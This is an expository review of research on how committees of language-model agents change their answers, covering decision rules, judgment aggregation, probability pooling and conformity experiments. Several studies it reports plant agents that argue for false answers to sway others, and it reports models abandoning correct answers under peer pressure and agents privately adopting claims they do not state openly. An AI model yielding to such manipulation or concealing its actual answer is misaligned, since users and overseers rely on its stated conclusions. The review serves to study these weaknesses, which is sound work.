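# Whether groups of language-model agents revise conclusions that no single member would revise

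## What does it mean for a group of language models to change its mind?

A language model is a program that continues text by computing a probability for every fragment that could come next, picking one, and repeating. An agent is a running instance of a model with its own prompt and memory of the conversation, and many agents can run on copies of one model. A committee is several agents that work together to give one joint answer to a question. Developers build committees hoping that the members will catch one another's errors.

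A group of agents can end a discussion with a different answer from the one it started with. We learn little about the group from that alone, because a single agent will often change its answer too if asked again. The harder question is whether groups change their answer when each member, working alone on the same material, would have kept its own.

Testing one model at a time may not predict what a committee of such models will conclude. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulated populations of agents whose choices followed probabilities taken from four models. Randomly paired agents each picked one of two words and scored points if they matched. For the pair *her* and *his*, single agents of all four models had nearly identical leanings, yet populations of two models settled on *her* and populations of the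 other two on *his*. With some other pairs, the population settled on the word that its members had initially disfavoured. The game rewards agreement for its own sake, which a committee answering a factual question is not supposed to do, so this result is only a warning. By contrast, Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had committees of two or three recent models discuss 50 opinion questions, and members chose the same option at the end as at the start in 92–97% of comparisons.

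### A typical run

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, wrote the usual procedure down formally. It goes like this:

1. Each agent receives the question and answers it privately.
2. In each later round, every agent receives the question again, together with the answers from the previous round, and answers anew. All agents do this at the same time.
3. After the last round, a decision rule turns the members' final answers into one collective conclusion.

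The middle step is deliberation, which papers often call multi-agent debate, though the agents don't have to take opposing sides. Without any rounds of deliberation, the procedure is just a poll. The decision rule is most often a majority vote, but it can also be an average of numerical estimates or a summary by an agent acting as chair.

In *The Cost of Consensus*, for example, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran committees of ten agents for three rounds on hard arithmetic problems. From the second round on, each agent read its own previous answer and those of its nine peers, the most confident first. Each peer's answer came with a stated confidence from 0 to 100 and a short rationale. The prompt stated that the agent had already solved the problem, that its teammates might be wrong, and that it could update or keep its answer. The committee's answer was the most common one among its members.

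### What counts as a belief

These experiments can mostly avoid the dispute over whether anything inside a language model should be called a "belief", because they use measurable substitutes. The simplest is the answer that the agent gives. A finer one is a probability. If twenty fresh copies of the same agent are asked a question and fourteen answer yes, the agent's belief in "yes" is recorded as 0.7. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) states the usually tacit assumption behind this method, which is that the share of sampled answers equals the model's credence (its degree of confidence). This assumption can fail, in which case variation among the answers reflects the sampling process and is only weak evidence about the belief.

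A model's belief can also be estimated without sampling many responses. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) read off the probability that a model assigns to each two-digit percentage it could write, then averaged the percentages, weighted by those probabilities. Another method is to ask the model for a number. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), that single answer recovered over 90% of the predictive power of a belief inferred from many responses, at least for the best models. It was a much poorer summary for weak models.

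How much a group appears to change its mind also depends on whether one measures private answers or public statements. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) asked agents for a private answer after every round, in a separate call that the rest of the group could not see. In groups of ten, three planted agents kept arguing for a false answer. Once exposed to the claim, the other agents gave the false answer in private in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it openly in only 19.7%. Someone who read only the transcript would conclude that most members had not changed their minds.

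Models can also hold the same belief with different firmness. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) compared models that had reached the same estimate by different routes. In models of 27 to 32 billion parameters, a summary stating that there had been 64 observations could carry up to five times the weight of the 64 observations themselves. Two members of a group can therefore cast the same vote and then respond quite differently to the next message. Qian describes such measurements as responses in context rather than lasting beliefs, which seems right. Below, "revision" means only a change from one answer to another between two recorded points in time.

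### Two readings of the question

The claim that a group revises a conclusion no single member would revise can be read in a strong or a weak sense. In the strong sense, the group's conclusion changes even though every member keeps its answer. In the weak sense, members do change their answers, but none of them would have done so alone.

The strong reading is impossible in the simplest kind of committee, where a fixed set of members decides one yes-or-no question by majority vote and an odd number of members rules out ties. The collective conclusion is C = V(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the vote of member i and V returns whichever answer has more votes. Because V has no other input, the length of the discussion and the quality of the arguments can affect C only through the votes. If every vote is the same after the discussion as before it, C is the same too. So whenever C changes from yes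 to no, at least one member has also changed from yes to no. In a committee of five that began with a unanimous yes, at least three members must have changed.

The argument holds only if the vote is a plain one. Bertalanič and Fortuna's committees had ten members, so ties could occur, and their rule settled a tie in favour of the answer whose supporters stated the higher total confidence. Under that rule, a committee split five to five can reverse its conclusion when one member reports a different confidence, even if all ten keep their answers. The better-known voting paradoxes become possible when a group answers several linked questions instead of one, or combines numerical estimates instead of votes.

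The argument is also about votes, which are not the same as beliefs. Suppose that three members each lean towards yes with probability 0.6 and that each vote is a random draw from that leaning, which is roughly how Choi and colleagues model an agent. The majority then votes yes with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. Two rounds of voting will give different results about 46% of the time (2 × 0.648 × 0.352), even though no member's belief has changed. So if a member changes its mind only when its underlying probability changes, even the simplest committee can satisfy the strong reading by luck.

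### The solo control

The weak reading is a claim about what each member would have done alone, so testing it requires a second experiment, the solo control. In it, each member gets the same question, evidence and number of turns as in the committee, but no messages from other members. A member's individual stability is how often it keeps its answer in the solo control. A group-only revision is a change in the group's conclusion that no member makes to its own answer in the solo control.

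A single model can change its answers often without any influence from a group. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, thousands of multiple-choice exam questions and selected those on which the copies disagreed. Each copy then answered again under several conditions. With no information about its peers, it changed its answer in 37% of cases. After seeing the peers' answers, it changed in 47% of cases, but 55% of those changes came from copies that also changed when alone, though not always to the same answer. Without the condition in which copies answered alone, an observer would have attributed all of those changes to the group.

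The figure depends heavily on the model. In the same kind of test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its answer in 12% of cases without seeing its peers' answers, and Qwen3-Plus did so in 74%. Qwen3-Plus changed less often when it saw its peers' answers (48%), so seeing them seems to have made it more stable. The test included only contested questions, and answers would presumably be more stable across all questions. Still, "would have kept its answer" describes Qwen3-Plus in only about a quarter of these cases.

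A committee should be compared with a control that has the same number of turns and votes, not with a model that answers once. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's results, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, got 25.6% of the arithmetic problems right when asked once. Committees of ten copies got 58.8% after three rounds of discussion, but ten copies that went through the same three rounds without any contact got 61.0%. The extra turns and votes therefore account for the committee's whole 33-point gain over the single model. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) found much the same across 23 models. Three agents over three rounds beat a single agent wherever the task left room for improvement, but they had no advantage over a vote among nine independent samples.

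The wording of a prompt matters as much as the number of turns. When Hao and colleagues gave GPT-4o a previous answer and asked it to "answer this question again", it changed 8.8% of answers. When they asked it to "reconsider", it changed 16.7%. If a committee were prompted to reconsider and its control to answer again, the difference in wording alone could produce an apparent "effect of discussion" of about eight percentage points.

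Studies that remove peers' messages differ in what they put in their place. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, sent each agent the usual round message with the peers' responses cut out. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) instead filled the gap with the agent's own earlier output, formatted like a message from a teammate. This keeps the layout constant, but the agent appears to have a teammate who agrees with it. The label probably affects the result, because Batra and colleagues found that marking the same text as the reader's own, with no other change, shifted the reader's preference between answers about 40 times as much as moving the text elsewhere in the prompt.

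A control without peers can also help separate the group's effects from changes that would have happened anyway. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated unknown quantities with and without seeing their peers' numbers. The estimates converged only when the models saw those numbers, but accuracy improved slightly in both arms, so that gain came from the extra passes. (A parsing fault garbled some of the displayed peer values, which may have made the arm with peers do slightly worse.) Dhayalkar measured how models change a stated probability after hearing from one peer. In 41% of updates, Llama-3.1-8B's new figure fell outside the range between its original figure and the peer's. But the model also drifts without hearing from a peer, and only 3.7% of updates both left the range and ran against that drift, so drift may explain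 most of what looks like a group pushing its members to extremes.

Some effects remain large when compared with the control. Batra and colleagues ran groups of three for twelve rounds. Of the groups that began divided, roughly 94–99% ended unanimous when members read one another's responses, compared with about 36% when they did not.

### Four sources of a group-only revision

When a committee reaches a conclusion that none of its members would have reached alone, the change can come from the decision rule, social influence, pooled evidence or chance.

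The decision rule can reverse a group's conclusion even when no member changes its answer, as in the tie-break above. It can also magnify a small change. In a committee split three to two, the outcome reverses if one member of the majority switches. Researchers can find out how much the rule contributes by applying it to the members' final answers from their solo controls and comparing the result with the group's conclusion.

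Social influence is a change that happens because other agents hold a view. It is hard to isolate because a peer's message also carries information. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, separated the two by having an agent answer the same question a second time under three conditions. In the first, the agent just answered again. In the second, it first read candidate answer text with no hint that anyone held that view. In the third, it first read the same content as the opinions of six named people. A difference between the last two conditions suggests that the attribution had an effect, but six opinions also repeat the claim six times. Guerra and colleagues therefore added a condition that repeated the claim six times without names.

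Evidence can be spread over the members so that the committee as a whole has enough to justify the right answer but no single member does. "The same evidence" in the definition of the solo control then becomes ambiguous. It could mean the member's own share or everything the committee had, and it is worth running both versions. A member that keeps its answer with its own share but changes it when given the full set needed only the additional evidence. In practice, members may share less evidence than they appear to. *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (2026) gave each agent a different passage, but the messages between agents contained only the extracted answers, without the passage or the reasoning. An agent that switches after such a message is relying on another agent's answer without seeing the evidence for it. From the outside, this looks exactly like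 conformity, which means switching because others give an answer, whether or not it is right.

Chance is the easiest source of group-only revision to underrate. Hao and colleagues put identical questions to isolated copies of GPT-4o, and 22.4% of the pairs of answers disagreed. Suppose three members all start with yes, and each has a one-in-five chance of switching to no during the rounds, whether it runs alone or in a committee. If each member gets one solo run, all three keep their answer about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). In a separate committee run, at least two of the three switch about 10% of the time. About 5% of such committees will therefore seem to revise an answer that no member would revise alone, even though the members had no effect on one another. Requiring each member to keep its answer in ten solo runs lowers the figure to about one in 8,000.

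## Can a vote change the group's conclusion when no member has changed its own?

A group can reverse its conclusion while every member keeps its own if the group votes on the reasons for the conclusion rather than on the conclusion itself, or if it averages its members' probabilities. At least one member must still change something else, such as its view on one of the reasons or its degree of confidence.

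### Voting on premises

Suppose a conclusion holds only if two premises, p and q, are both true. Three members vote on each premise separately, and the committee accepts the conclusion if both premises get a majority. At first A accepts both premises, B accepts only p, and C accepts neither. The committee therefore rejects q, and with it the conclusion. Then new evidence convinces C that q is true:

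| | p | q | Conclusion (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | no, then yes | no |
| Majority | yes | no, then yes | no |

The committee now accepts both p and q, each by two votes to one, so it accepts the conclusion. C still rejects the conclusion because C still rejects p. A direct vote on the conclusion would have failed two to one both before and after the new evidence.

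This can happen without any discussion among the members. In a solo control with the same new evidence, C would accept q and all three would keep their answers on the conclusion. The change is therefore a group-only revision, explained entirely by the decision rule. A researcher who recorded only the members' answers on the conclusion could not explain the change.

A group can even adopt a conclusion that all of its members reject. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each would do so only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice. Yet every premise has a two-to-one majority, so the group would accept the sacrifice if it decided by voting on each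 premise. The same procedure could also make the group revise its conclusion. Suppose the worker who finds the loss unbearable had at first also doubted the guard. The group would then have rejected the sacrifice. If a test convinced that worker that the guard was effective, the group would switch to accepting the sacrifice, though every worker would oppose it both before and after the test.

List and Pettit call this problem the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already found it in courts with several judges, where a ruling can depend on whether the judges vote on the separate legal issues or on the verdict. If three members accept or reject each of two premises by tossing a fair coin for each, voting on the premises and voting on the conclusion give different results in 6 of the 64 possible patterns of votes, or about 9%. This is only a rough guide, because real members don't vote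 at random.

Linked questions can also lead to inconsistency when a group votes on them at different times. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes, votes in June to spend more on defence, and in September has to decide whether to cut spending elsewhere. Suppose everyone agrees that the party can't do the first two without the third. One member favours all three measures, a second favours only the tax cut, and a third favours only the defence spending. Each member is consistent, but the party has majorities for the tax cut, for the defence spending and against cuts elsewhere. In September it must either overrule a majority or reverse an earlier decision. If it reverses the tax cut, it has revised a conclusion although no member has changed its mind. A committee of agents that keeps a record of its past answers could face the same choice.

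### List and Pettit's theorem

One might hope that a cleverer rule would avoid the dilemma. List and Pettit proved that no rule can do so while meeting a few modest-looking conditions. Their theorem applies to any group of two or more whose agenda includes p, q, "p and q" and the negation of "p and q". It assumes that each member's judgments are complete (for every proposition, the member accepts either it or its negation), consistent, and deductively closed (the member accepts whatever follows from what it accepts). The rule should then satisfy three conditions:

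- **Universal domain:** it works for every possible combination of such members.
- **Anonymity:** swapping the members around makes no difference to the result.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

No rule that satisfies all three always gives the group judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed.

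Suppose one of three members accepts both p and q, another accepts only p, and the third accepts only q. Then p, q, and the negation of "p and q" each have two supporters. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that propositions with equal support get equal treatment, so the group must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. Rejecting all three is also a contradiction, because completeness then requires the group to accept "p and q", which implies p.

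A group therefore has to give up at least one condition, and familiar committee designs give up different ones. Appointing a chair whose judgments become the group's gives up anonymity. Voting on the premises and deducing the rest gives up systematicity. Requiring a supermajority gives up completeness, because the group will sometimes have no view. List and Pettit cite a result that with k propositions (counting each proposition and its negation as one), a threshold above (k − 1)/k guarantees consistency. For p, q and "p and q", this means a threshold above two thirds, so a committee of three would have to be unanimous.

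The remaining option is to keep majority voting and hope that the members' disagreements don't make the group's judgments inconsistent. They won't if the members can be lined up so that, for every proposition, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. With an odd number of members, the group's judgments are then the same as the middle member's. Discussion might produce this pattern of views, though List and Pettit don't assume it will.

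The part of systematicity that matters for revision is that the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on votes about that proposition. Under a rule with this feature, the group's conclusion can't change unless a member changes its vote on that conclusion. But the group may contradict itself or fail to reach a view. Voting on premises avoids the contradiction by letting votes on other propositions determine the conclusion, which is why C's change of mind about q could reverse the group's conclusion.

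Individual members can also become inconsistent by averaging their beliefs with those of others. Wenmackers, Vanpoucke and Douven (2012), in *Probability of Inconsistencies in Theory Revision*, modelled agents who hold a set of linked beliefs and move to a kind of average of the sets close to their own. An agent that started consistent had less than a 2% chance of becoming inconsistent after one update, and the chance shrank with more members or more issues. But the model draws each agent's starting set independently, with every consistent set equally likely. Agents running on copies of one language model would presumably start with much more similar beliefs, so the 2% figure may not apply to them.

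### Averaging probabilities

Suppose instead that each member reports a probability that some claim is true, and the committee answers yes if the average is above one half. If three members report 0.45, 0.45 and 0.55, the average is about 0.483, so the committee answers no.

Now all three see the same weak piece of evidence, which is 1.1 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, multiplies each member's odds, p/(1 − p), by this likelihood ratio of 1.1. For the two members at 0.45, the odds rise from 0.818 to 0.9, which is a probability of 0.474. The member at 0.55 moves to 0.573. The average is now 0.507, so the committee says yes, even though two members still think the claim is probably false and one still thinks it is probably true.

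This can happen because an average, unlike a majority vote, depends on how far each member's probability is from one half as well as which side it is on. If the committee used the median instead, its probability would go from 0.45 to 0.474 and its answer would still be no. With an odd number of members, the median is above one half exactly when most members are, so the group's answer cannot change unless a member's does, just as in a majority vote.

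Averaging can also give different results for the same members and evidence, depending on whether the committee averages before or after updating. Suppose two members start at 0.9 and 0.1 and receive evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. If the committee averages first, it gets 0.5, and the evidence raises this to 0.80. If the members update first, they reach 0.973 and 0.308, which average to 0.64. A committee that acts only above 0.7 would therefore act if it averaged first but not if its members updated first.

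Multiplying instead of adding solves this. Give each member i a weight wᵢ, with the weights summing to one, and let the group's odds be the weighted geometric mean of the members' odds o₁, …, oₙ:

group odds = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ

If everyone sees evidence with likelihood ratio L, each member's odds become L × oᵢ. The group's odds then change by a factor of L^(w₁ + … + wₙ), which equals L because the weights sum to 1, so updating before or after pooling gives the same answer. In the example, the members' odds of 9 and 1/9 have a geometric mean of 1, and evidence with L = 4 raises it to 4, a probability of 0.80. Updating first gives odds of 36 and 4/9, whose geometric mean is also 4.

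Statisticians call a pooling rule externally Bayesian if it gives the same result whether members update on the evidence before or after pooling. Genest (1984) proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that, under certain regularity conditions, the weighted geometric mean is the only such formula. The group can still cross one half under this formula when no member does. For the members at 0.45, 0.45 and 0.55, it gives 0.483 before the evidence and 0.507 after, almost exactly what averaging gives.

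The right weights also depend on who has seen the evidence. Suppose a group has three members, each with a weight of one third, and only one reads a document with a likelihood ratio of 8. The group's odds are multiplied by the cube root of 8, which is 2, so the group uses only part of what that member learned. Giving every member a weight of one fixes this, but if all three read the same document, the group's odds are then multiplied by 8³ = 512. No fixed set of weights handles both situations correctly. In *A theory of Bayesian groups*, Dietrich (2019) examines six versions of the requirement that groups update by Bayes' rule, which differ in who learns the information and whether the group has probabilities for it. Plain averaging fails all six, and different versions require different forms of geometric pooling.

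Dietrich thinks this rules out averaging for anyone who accepts the Bayesian picture, but acknowledges that some philosophers defend averaging by questioning whether Bayes' rule is always the right way to update. A more practical worry for committees of language models is that the guarantee about order holds only if the members themselves update by Bayes' rule, and models that give a summary several times the weight of the observations behind it don't. Geometric pooling also gives every member a veto, because one reported probability of zero makes the group's probability zero. That might be reasonable among people who claim certainty only when they have proof, but it could let one overconfident agent settle the question for everyone.

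Kostka and Chudziak, in *Epistemically-Constrained Belief Harmonization* (2026), object that pooling can hide why members disagree. For example, an agent whose training data ended two years ago may be unable to distinguish outcomes that an agent with a current database can. Their alternative moves each agent towards a shared target only as far as the agent's own information allows. They illustrate it with two numerical scenarios but did not run it on language models.

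### Does the group believe its conclusion?

Suppose a committee accepts p and q by majority, but most of its members reject the conclusion. Philosophers disagree about whether the committee *believes* the conclusion. On the simplest view, which Anthony Quinton defended in the 1970s, a group believes something if all or most of its members do. On this view, the committee of A, B and C never believed its conclusion, and only its official position changed.

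The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* sets out the standard objections to equating a group's belief with a belief its members share, which come mostly from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert. A company could have a dress-code committee and a telephone committee with the same members, all of whom think spandex is unsuitable for the office and know that the others agree. The dress-code committee could have a view about spandex while the telephone committee has none, so a shared belief doesn't seem to be enough for a group belief. It doesn't seem to be necessary either, because politicians who privately oppose a ban may all vote for it under pressure from their constituents, and most people would then say that the group supports the ban.

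In *Modelling collective belief* (1987), Gilbert proposed that a group believes something when its members jointly accept it. Critics reply that this describes a policy of acting as if something were true rather than a belief. Townsend tries to meet this objection by requiring members to commit jointly to the claim *as true*. Agents in a typical experiment are unlikely to satisfy either version, since the researcher usually picks the decision rule for them.

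In *Group agency and supervenience* (2006), List and Pettit argue from the discursive dilemma that a rational group's judgment on a proposition can't, in general, be a function of its members' judgments on that proposition alone. It depends on their whole sets of judgments. They don't think this makes group agency mysterious, but they do think a group can hold judgments that depart from those of its members.

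*How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) disputes a stronger claim in the book *Group Agency*, that facts about group agents don't readily reduce to facts about individuals and can't be predicted from facts about the members. It argues that this claim doesn't follow from the dilemma. The small example supports that objection, at least on prediction, because anyone who knows the rule and how A, B and C judge p and q can work out the committee's conclusion. Knowing only how they judge the conclusion isn't enough, but that supports a much weaker claim than the book's.

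Roth (2014), in *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, argues that the dilemma can't show that groups have minds without support from another argument. One candidate is that the best social science requires group minds, but rival theories explain the same events through individuals. Another is that people with a shared goal need their group to be consistent to achieve it. Roth replies that this doesn't explain why it is rational for an individual to take part. B, for instance, would need a reason to go along with a conclusion that B rejects.

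Experiments can go ahead without settling whether a committee's conclusion counts as a belief, since its users will act on the conclusion either way.

### What decision rules do in real committees

In the available comparisons of decision rules, a committee answers one question at a time and doesn't vote on premises. The comparisons therefore can't reveal a discursive dilemma, but they give some idea of how much the outcome depends on the rule.

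Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, used one GPT-4o agent per person to re-create groups from an earlier experiment with people. The agents discussed a policy problem in a shared chat and then answered privately. The group's decision was the median answer, or the leader's answer if the group had one.

In the transcripts that Zhu and colleagues examined closely, agents rarely changed their positions. One group of five had to choose between saving 200 lives for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving 600. Four members preferred the safe policy and one preferred the gamble, and none had switched after seven rounds. A majority vote or a median would choose the safe policy, a unanimity rule would give no decision, and the group would have gambled if the dissenter had been its leader. In a group with a leader, the advisers spent eleven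 rounds adding safeguards to a trade proposal from China. At the end, the leader supported the proposal more strongly than any adviser did, much as it had at the start. Zhu and colleagues conclude that when agents hold their positions this firmly, the leader's authority or the aggregation rule determines the outcome.

This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from selected transcripts, and the prompts told agents to stay in character as people with particular attitudes to risk, which probably made them less likely to change their answers. The decision rule also matters only when members still disagree after the discussion. On the choice between the safe policy and the gamble, the average variance of final answers within groups of equals was 0.203, about what a four-to-one split among five members produces. On the other two tasks it was 0.021 and 0.013, so most members gave nearly the same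 answer and most rules would have led to nearly the same decision.

Other experiments compare decision rules by accuracy. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) had three agents with different expert roles discuss questions under four voting rules and three consensus rules, which required more than half, more than two thirds or all of the agents to agree on a shared answer. With Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, consensus scored an average of 2.8 percentage points higher on three tests of knowledge, while voting scored an average of 13.2 points higher on three tests of reasoning.

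Voting's advantage over consensus on reasoning tasks varied widely. Voting scored 54.8% against 28.4% for consensus on a set of long murder mysteries, but 58.6% against 58.4% on a set of multistep questions. The committees also differed in how long they talked, not just in their decision rule. Those that voted talked for 3.4 rounds on average and those that sought consensus for 1.4, because consensus rules stopped the discussion as soon as enough agents agreed. Under one voting rule, agents could approve as many answers as they liked. They often approved everything, and 59% of discussions ended without a decision.

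Kaesberg (2024) reported a similar pattern in an earlier master's thesis, *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*. The thesis also tested a rule under which one agent acts as judge, and this rule did well on logical tasks. Because the thesis used the same family of models, it isn't independent confirmation.

A newer comparison suggests that the better rule depends on the model as well as the task. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *L-MAD*, asked committees of three whether articles of Japanese law supported a given statement. These were the average accuracies over three years of test questions:

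| Model | Consensus | Voting | Best single-model method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 64.5% | 68.5% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.2% | 89.4% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 88.5% | 84.8% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.6% | 85.2% | 90.0% |

Voting did better than consensus with the two 8-billion-parameter models, which fits the 2025 result for reasoning tasks, but consensus did better with the two larger models. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that small models adopt one another's answers too easily when they have to agree, while larger ones can correct one another's mistakes. That is plausible, but each year's test had only 73 to 109 questions, so a gap of three points is about three questions. For two of the four models, neither committee beat the best single-model method.

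These comparisons can't isolate the effect of counting votes differently, because each rule was tested on separate discussions. An agent under a consensus rule has to state whether it agrees with the others, and this may change what it says next. A cleaner test would apply several rules to the same set of final answers, as one can do by hand with the group that split four to one.

Under Nguyen and colleagues' consensus rule, a committee's position can change without any member changing its own. The rule requires unanimity at first, but at the turn limit it accepts agreement of more than 66%. A committee of three that is split two to one throughout therefore has no conclusion until the limit, when it adopts the majority's answer.

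## Does a model that is steady alone stay steady among others?

Under a plain majority vote, a committee's conclusion changes only if some members change their answers. An agent that keeps its answer when working alone often changes it after reading what others answered, and how consistently a model answers alone is a poor guide to how easily its peers can sway it.

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch tested whether people would stick to a correct judgment when a group contradicted it. Each subject had to say which of three lines matched a fourth after several actors all gave the same wrong answer. The task was so easy that Asch could attribute wrong answers matching the actors' to the group's influence. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) reports that Asch's subjects gave the actors' answer about 32% of the time, but only 5.5% of the time when one other person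 gave the right answer.

Experiments on language models replace the actors with text, usually a few lines in a prompt that the researcher writes or copies from another model's output, so every agent meets the same opposition. These scripted peers can't respond to the agent, so the experiments test a single step of deliberation and provide little evidence about populations that interact freely.

Soffer and colleagues gave 12 open models a text version of Asch's line-comparison test and eight other tests, with seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. On average, the models switched to the peers' answer 13.3% of the time, or 6.7% if they reasoned step by step first. That is well below the human rate. One small model, Llama-3.2-3B, conformed 40.8% of the time, while no other model exceeded 16.9%. Other experiments, with harder questions or different models, found much higher rates.

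### Consistency is not resistance

The most direct test of whether a model that is steady alone stays steady among others is in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026). Two agents label the same text separately, and each gives a short explanation. If their labels differ, one of them, the judge, reads both labels and explanations and labels the text again. Laustsen and colleagues ran each step ten times with seven open models on three yes-or-no tasks: whether a statement is positive, whether the answer to a common-sense question is yes, and whether a remark is sarcastic.

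Let p be the share of solo runs in which the judge gives the peer's label, and q the share of runs in which it gives that label after reading the peer's answer. The peer's effect on that item is then

shift = q − p

If the judge calls a remark literal in all ten solo runs, but sarcastic in nine of ten runs after a peer has called it sarcastic, the shift is 0.9. Positive shifts make up the influence score, which runs from 0 (the peer has no effect) to 1 (the judge always switches to the peer's answer). Negative shifts make up a separate backfiring score. A model's susceptibility is its average influence score as a judge.

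Susceptibility was high even in models that rarely changed their answers when alone. On the sarcasm task, Gemma-27b alone gave the same label in all ten runs on 99.95% of items, according to the paper's text (its table of labels implies about 98%). Its susceptibility was 0.89. That figure is an average that gives rare kinds of disagreement as much weight as common ones, which could have inflated it. But Gemma-27b's answers moved almost completely to the peer's label whatever its starting probability, so they also changed on items where it had been steady alone.

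Across models and tasks, consistency correlated positively with susceptibility (0.61), so the models that were steadier alone tended to be easier to sway. I would not rely on the exact figure, which seems to come from only twelve data points (four models on three tasks).

 

One reason for the pattern may be that a model can be consistent because it favors one label regardless of the item. On the sarcasm task, Gemma-27b gave one particular label in every run to 91.6% of items, although the true labels split almost evenly. GPT-20b, whose labels varied between runs on 58% of the same items, had the lowest susceptibility of any model on the task (0.28).

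An item that a judge labels the same way in all ten runs has an individual stability of 1, as far as ten runs can show. A single message from a different model often reversed such labels, which is why these results matter for group-only revisions. A committee of copies of one model would not have shown these reversals, because copies that always give the same label would not disagree.

Disagreement sometimes made the judge favor its first answer more strongly instead. This happened in about 15% of exchanges on sarcasm, 12% on common sense and 7% on sentiment, and in more than 40% for some pairs of models. The effect can appear only on items where the judge had sometimes given the peer's label when answering alone, since otherwise p is already zero and cannot fall. Qwen-72b showed the effect most strongly.

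When Qwen-72b judged sarcasm against Llama-70b, most of its hardening came from rereading its own earlier answer rather than from reacting against its peer. Its influence score was 0.13 and its backfiring score −0.58 when it could see that answer, but 0.76 and −0.03 when Laustsen and colleagues removed the answer from the prompt. Llama-70b's scores barely changed in the same test, so whether an agent sees its previous answer can strongly affect how steady it looks, depending on the model.

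The listening model affected the outcome more than the speaking model did, since susceptibility to persuasion varied about twice as much as persuasiveness across models and tasks. Small models often persuaded larger ones. What the speaker wrote also mattered. GPT-20b's explanations averaged 23 words and Llama-70b's averaged 7, and when Laustsen and colleagues swapped the two models' labels and explanations, both models still gave more weight to GPT-20b's.

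Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, also found that longer arguments for a wrong answer lowered accuracy more. In their set-up, one agent made the final decision after reading responses from five peers, some of which were told to argue for a wrong answer. Most models coped with one or two misleading peers, but their accuracy fell sharply at three, when those peers became the majority. When all five argued for a wrong answer, Gemma3 12B got fewer than 10% of questions right. Larger models were better at misleading the deciding agent, unlike in Laustsen and colleagues' mixed pairs, perhaps because inventing a case for a falsehood takes more skill than explaining one's own label.

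### What a unanimous group can reverse

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open models on questions with known answers. Each model first answered alone. It then saw the same question again with the answers of up to four "other AI assistants", which the researchers had scripted. The questions came from MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects), GPQA (hard multiple-choice science questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions with no options to choose from). The table gives the share of initially right answers that models dropped in favour of the peers' wrong one:

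| Peers | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Three wrong, one right | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong, plain statement | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four wrong, "absolutely certain" | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Four wrong, with a one-line reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

Hussain and Nielbo had no condition in which models simply answered again, so some of these answers might have changed anyway. But that can't explain much of the effect, because a model that abandoned the right option at random would pick the peers' choice from the three wrong ones only about a third of the time. When models abandoned a right answer, they switched to the peers' option 84% of the time on MMLU and 89% on GPQA. On SimpleQA, where they could write any answer, they gave the peers' exact answer 88% of the time.

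Some of the right answers were lucky guesses, which a model presumably gives up more easily than answers it knows. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and picks at random among four options on the rest. Its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. Average accuracy on GPQA was 36.9%, so k is about 0.16. Lucky guesses would account for 21 of those 36.9 percentage points, or 57% of the right answers. The same calculation gives about 12% for MMLU.

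To screen out guesses, Hussain and Nielbo singled out answers that a model had also kept against a single wrong peer. Four wrong peers still reversed 14.7% of these on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA, compared with 73.4% and 84.0% of the remaining answers. The screen may well overcorrect, because it selects answers that had already withstood weaker pressure of the same kind. The effect is still substantial among these answers, which the models probably knew.

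Knowledge predicted resistance much better than size did. Across the 23 models, conformity on MMLU fell as accuracy rose (a correlation of −0.64) and had no relation to the number of active parameters (0.01). Across the 57 MMLU subjects, the correlation between conformity and accuracy was −0.92. On SimpleQA, models gave up answers that were numbers (77.5%) more readily than answers that were people's names (59.8%).

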